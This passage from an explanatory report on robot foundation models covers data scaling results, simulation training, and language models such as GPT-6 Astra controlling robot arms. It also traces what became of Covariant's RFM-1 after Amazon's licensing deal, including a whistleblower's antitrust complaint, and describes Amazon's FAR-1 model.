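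The most detailed evidence that scale helps comes from GEN-0. Generalist found that the model's error in predicting the next action on a task falls with the amount of pretraining data according to a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α.

L is the error, D is the number of recorded action sequences, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the task. If α were 0.1, for example, doubling the data would cut the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data. A curve like this lets developers predict how much data an improvement will take, even when the amount is very large. Model size also mattered, as a model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while versions with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. RFM-1, with 8 billion parameters, would have been large enough to keep benefiting if the threshold is similar for a different design.

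Prediction error is an imperfect measure of failure, because a small error at the moment of contact can make the robot drop the item, while a large one in mid-air may do no harm. Generalist also tested real robots, and more pretraining raised their success rates too. The highest rates, up to 99%, came when the company added a total of over 550 hours of data for the specific tasks.

GEN-1 reached 99% with about one hour of robot data per task:

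| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

These figures from Generalist are the best support so far for the fourth premise, and they undercut the second, because the pretraining contained no robot data. They don't isolate the effect of scale, because the company also changed its training methods, added reinforcement learning and altered how the model runs between the two models. The headline averages of 19%, 64% and 99% match the three tasks in the table, and Generalist says other tasks it has tried fall short.

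GEN-1 also packed blocks 1,800 times in a row. If the attempts were independent and the run was not selected for its length, the failure rate is below about 0.17% with 95% confidence, which is close to what warehouse operators want. For the 200 boxes it folded in a row, the same calculation gives an upper limit of only 1.5%. Folding a box takes about 12 seconds, so a 1% failure rate would mean three failures an hour.

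More data can also make a robot worse. Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry recordings by speed and quality, then trained on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and finally on all of them. Adding the poorer recordings could lower performance unless they were labelled for speed, quality and mistakes, in which case the model kept improving and the operator could ask for a fast, high-quality attempt at run time. This favours working fleets, which record failures all day and can often detect automatically whether an item reached the right box. Satish and colleagues also report encouraging results from Ambi, where PRIME-1's errors in depth kept falling as they added warehouse data, with no significant levelling off. Computing costs had limited them to about a tenth of Ambi's data. On the company's own task, the final model predicted whether a grasp would succeed with 16% less error than the system it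 replaced.

### Training in simulation

Simulation is one way round the shortage of recordings. Agrawal, who favours it, told Brumfiel that three hours of simulation can yield 100 days of data. Swiss researchers used it to train a drone that sometimes beat a skilled human racer, though wind or sunlight could disrupt its flight. Goldberg argues that handling objects is far harder to simulate than flying, because it depends on tiny deformations and on friction that nobody can measure well. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

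His own company, Ambi, is a partial counterexample. It trained its original grasping system in simulation, and the system worked well enough to sell. Lifting a parcel by suction involves simpler contact than most manual jobs, so simulation weakens the first two premises most in the area where Covariant worked.

Newer methods avoid some of the difficult physics. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning* (Fu, 2026) describes one that starts from a scan of the objects and one video of a person doing the task. Software then moves the scanned objects along varied versions of the recorded path and renders what a robot would see, without calculating forces. After ten minutes of human work, one graphics card produces demonstrations 27 times as fast as a teleoperator. Another approach has a language model write the robot's control code and rewards the model when the code works in simulation.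 The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* reports that this raised a small model's success at stacking cubes from 4% to 44% in simulation, and that it reached 76% on a real arm.

Kyle Vedder, one of the researchers behind π0.7, argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that imitating recordings won't produce highly reliable robots, however many recordings are used. He expects robots to need reinforcement learning in simulators built from real scenes, much as language models needed reinforcement learning to become dependable at mathematics. If he is right, the fourth premise leaves out this step.

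### Language models in direct control

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that could steer robot arms by naming the positions the gripper should move to. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that it briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of specialised robot models including π0.5. This was surprising because language models with direct low-level control had finished between 0 and 5.5% of tasks in tests by Anthropic. They did far better when they supervised a trained robot policy.

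Astra's skill is uneven. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that it put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. It averaged 19.6% on 16 two-armed tasks run by the robotics company XDOF, with 30 attempts at each. Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

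Neither result is near industrial reliability, but the rate of improvement seriously challenges the idea that general-purpose robots must be developed from a fleet of working robots. It casts less doubt on the idea that action data are scarce and valuable. Vedder writes that Astra's pretraining included first-person video and recordings of teleoperated robots. If so, OpenAI returned to robotics with the kind of data its old team had lacked, though the data did not come from robots doing paid work.

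Specialised models are still faster and cheaper. Williams notes that Astra pauses for seconds between movements and is far too large to run on the robot. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, found that Astra succeeded 90% of the time at choosing and handling the right object, against 30% for conventional control software. Each attempt with Astra cost about $5, which would come to $5,000 an hour for a warehouse arm making 1,000 picks an hour.

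## What became of RFM-1 at Covariant and Amazon

Less than six months after Covariant announced RFM-1, three of its four founders left for Amazon, which also licensed the company's models. In December 2026, the group they joined there introduced its own robotics model, FAR-1.

### RFM-1 with customers

Customers were due to get RFM-1 in the months after March 2024, but it is unclear how many did. In September, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Covariant's platform ran partly on in-house foundation models, including RFM-1. This does not show that any particular warehouse used RFM-1, because Chen had already used the term "robotics foundation model" for its predecessor.

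According to Michel (2024), in *Amazon hires three of the founders of AI robotics company Covariant*, the company used "Covariant Brain" as the name for its robotics foundation models in general. A warehouse with the Covariant Brain in late 2024 could therefore have been running RFM-1, the older model or both. Covariant counted over 50 customers and partners and hundreds of robots, but those totals went back to its founding in 2017.

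GeekWire names the healthcare supplier McKesson, the German retailer Otto Group and the fulfilment company Radial as Covariant customers. Neither GeekWire nor Michel gives a success rate for RFM-1 in the field.

### The agreement with Amazon

Amazon announced the agreement on 30 August 2024. Amazon received a non-exclusive licence to Covariant's robotics foundation models, so Covariant could, at least in principle, still license them to others. Abbeel, Chen and Duan moved to Amazon with about a quarter of the staff, or roughly 40 people. Covariant continued to serve its customers under Ted Stinson, who had been its chief operating officer, and Tianhao Zhang, the fourth founder.

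Amazon's announcement mentioned the models but not the tens of millions of trajectories used to train them. A company with only a model can run it or train it further, but can't use the original recordings to train a different one. Some of Covariant's customers, such as Otto Group, which competes with Amazon in online retail, might have objected to sharing the recordings.

Covariant's people were probably worth more to Amazon than the licence. Covariant had never published a technical paper on RFM-1, so much of the knowledge of how to build such a model was available only from the people who had built one. Fridman's *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* makes a similar argument about a series of these deals, known as "reverse acquihires". A large company hires a startup's founders and key employees, then pays what remains of the startup for a licence without formally acquiring it. Fridman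 argues that the buyer really acquires know-how, and that US merger law could treat this as the purchase of an asset.

Fridman puts the price of the Covariant deal at $380 million, about three-fifths of the company's reported 2023 valuation of $625 million. That is a lot to pay for a non-exclusive licence. According to GeekWire, Bloomberg had reported the month before that Amazon was interested in a takeover.

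The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that a whistleblower had complained to US regulators about Amazon's deal with Covariant. According to Fabbri, in *Whistleblower Alleges Amazon’s AI Licensing Deal Violated Antitrust Laws*, the complaint noted that the price exceeded the $119.5 million that typically triggers a merger filing. It also alleged that the terms restricted Covariant's sales of its technology and left it a "zombie" company. Amazon defended the deal as legal and, according to Newsmax's *Whistleblower* (2025), said Covariant remained free to pursue other deals. The Federal Trade Commission was reviewing the complaint at the time. A year later, its chairman announced an investigation of such deals by large technology companies, according to a letter from senators (U.S. Senate, 2026).

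### A fleet of 750,000 robots

The deal was attractive for RFM-1 because of Amazon's scale. *Amazon Boosted by Covariant* compared Covariant's hundreds of robots with Amazon's more than 750,000 and concluded that the agreement would increase the installed base by several orders of magnitude.

This comparison is misleading, because most of Amazon's robots probably had no use for a picking model. When the company deployed its millionth robot in June 2025, it described its fleet as one of "industrial mobile robots" (Field Technologies Online, *Amazon Launches A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet*, 2025). According to The Robot Report, the main types are Hercules, which lifts and moves up to 567 kilograms of inventory; Titan, which carries up to 1,134 kilograms; and Pegasus, which transports single packages on a built-in conveyor. None of them has to work out how to grip an item,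 and records of their journeys would teach a model little about doing so.

Amazon had robotic arms too, and even a small share of such a fleet would be large by Covariant's standards. If 1% of the 750,000 were picking arms working at 1,000 picks an hour, a ten-hour day would yield

7,500 arms × 1,000 picks per hour × 10 hours = 75,000,000 picks,

or two and a half times the 30 million assumed earlier for the whole of RFM-1's training data. The deal could therefore have transformed the supply of picking data even if 99% of the fleet was irrelevant to it.

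Amazon's first foundation model for its robot fleet dealt with traffic instead. DeepFleet, which Amazon announced along with its millionth robot, coordinates the movements of mobile robots. The company expected it to make their travel 10% more efficient. This was a sensible place to start because most of the robots were already producing the data it used.

In October 2025, Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. According to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), Amazon was no longer using Blue Jay in its operations by 25 February 2026, though it would keep the underlying technology. Amazon did not link Blue Jay to Covariant's models, so the withdrawal isn't evidence against them. But the withdrawal does show that owning the warehouses, robots and data doesn't guarantee that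 a new picking system will last.

### FAR-1

Covariant's founders joined Amazon's Frontier AI & Robotics (FAR) group. A recruitment notice, *Sr. Applied Scientist, FAR (Frontier AI & Robotics)*, names all three and lists foundation models, manipulation and the transfer of skills from simulation to real robots among the group's subjects. Amazon Science says the group uses Amazon's computing infrastructure and "rich real-world datasets", and one of its job descriptions calls for tools that handle the file formats used in robot simulators. The group was thus pursuing simulation as well as Covariant's original idea of learning from robots at work.

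In December 2026 it introduced FAR-1, a base model for robotics with 62 billion parameters. Of these, 60 billion are in a mixture-of-experts transformer. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most language models, and in an ordinary one nearly all the parameters take part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts transformer divides some of its layers into many smaller networks, called experts, and a component called a router selects a few of them for each token. The output of such a layer is

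y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts only.

Here x is the layer's input for one token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it. If the router selects two experts with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the layer adds 0.7 times the first output to 0.3 times the second and skips the other experts.

This lets a large model run with much less computation than its size suggests. If a tenth of the 60 billion parameters were active for each token, the computation would be close to that of an ordinary model with 6 billion, which is smaller than RFM-1. The model must still keep all 60 billion parameters in memory, because the router may send the next token to any of the experts. At two bytes per parameter, they occupy 120 gigabytes, while all of RFM-1 would fit in 16.

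Like RFM-1, FAR-1 turns its inputs and outputs into discrete tokens and can predict future video frames. It produces a 34-token answer in under 200 milliseconds, which is fast enough for warehouse work because it is less than 6% of a 3.6-second pick. A rectangle around an item takes four numbers, so at one token per number, an answer this short could mark the positions of about eight items.

Predicting a frame is likely to be slower. At 34 tokens in 200 milliseconds, each token takes up to 5.9 milliseconds. A frame of 1,024 tokens, the size assumed earlier for RFM-1, would then take about six seconds if the model produced them one after another. To compare several grasps during a pick, FAR-1 would need to encode each frame in fewer tokens or generate many tokens at once. It would also have to take each proposed grasp as an input.

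### How the two models compare

| | RFM-1 | FAR-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | March 2024, by Covariant | December 2026, by Amazon |
| Size | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion parameters, 60 billion of them in a mixture-of-experts transformer |
| Data types | Text, images, video, robot actions and sensor readings | Inputs and outputs as discrete tokens, including perception results and future frames |
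| Action output | Yes, such as a grasp | Not from the base model as described; manipulation is to be built on it |
| Speed | Video at about 5 frames a second | 34 tokens in under 200 milliseconds |
| Deployment | With no customers at launch | On about 500 production robots |

RFM-1 and FAR-1 differ most in their action output. Covariant meant RFM-1 to produce the movement itself. FAR-1 is nearly eight times larger, but its base model only works out what is in the scene and predicts what will happen next. Other software, or a later model trained on top of it, has to move the arm.

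This more cautious design lets Amazon improve a robot's perception without replacing the software that already controls it, and existing safety checks can still reject a bad movement. Perception should also transfer between robots more easily than movement does, because a parcel is in the same place whether a suction cup or a pair of fingers lifts it, though the right way to lift it may be quite different. However, even wide use of a perception model would not test the hardest part of Covariant's original promise.

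Some of the same people worked on RFM-1 and FAR-1, the models share some design ideas, and Amazon held a licence to RFM-1. These facts do not establish that FAR-1 contains any of RFM-1's code or parameters. The design similarities are weak evidence of reuse, because DeepMind's Gato used discrete tokens before either model and PsiBorg also combines tokens with predicted images.

FAR-1 trails other models on some benchmarks. This may matter less to Amazon than how the model performs on Amazon's own goods, but it is a reason not to treat 62 billion parameters as proof of general ability. Its deployment on 500 production robots is better evidence that it is useful, since mistakes there delay real orders. By that measure, FAR-1 is also well ahead of where RFM-1 was at launch. But the number of robots doesn't show how often the model fails, and older software or nearby workers could be making up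 for its failures.

The number is also small compared with the hopes of 2024. Five hundred robots are about 0.05% of Amazon's fleet of one million, and roughly as many as Covariant had in operation before the deal. Amazon plans a tenfold expansion in 2027, to about 5,000 robots, or 0.5% of the fleet.

Still, 5,000 robots could collect a lot of data. If each worked ten hours a day and Amazon kept all the recordings, they would produce 350,000 hours a week, 35 times the rate that Generalist reported in 2025 for its wearable devices. That is about 2,080 years of continuous recording each year. At that rate, closing Goldberg's gap of 100,000 years would take 48 years, or less if the fleet kept growing. But most of those hours would show only warehouse work.
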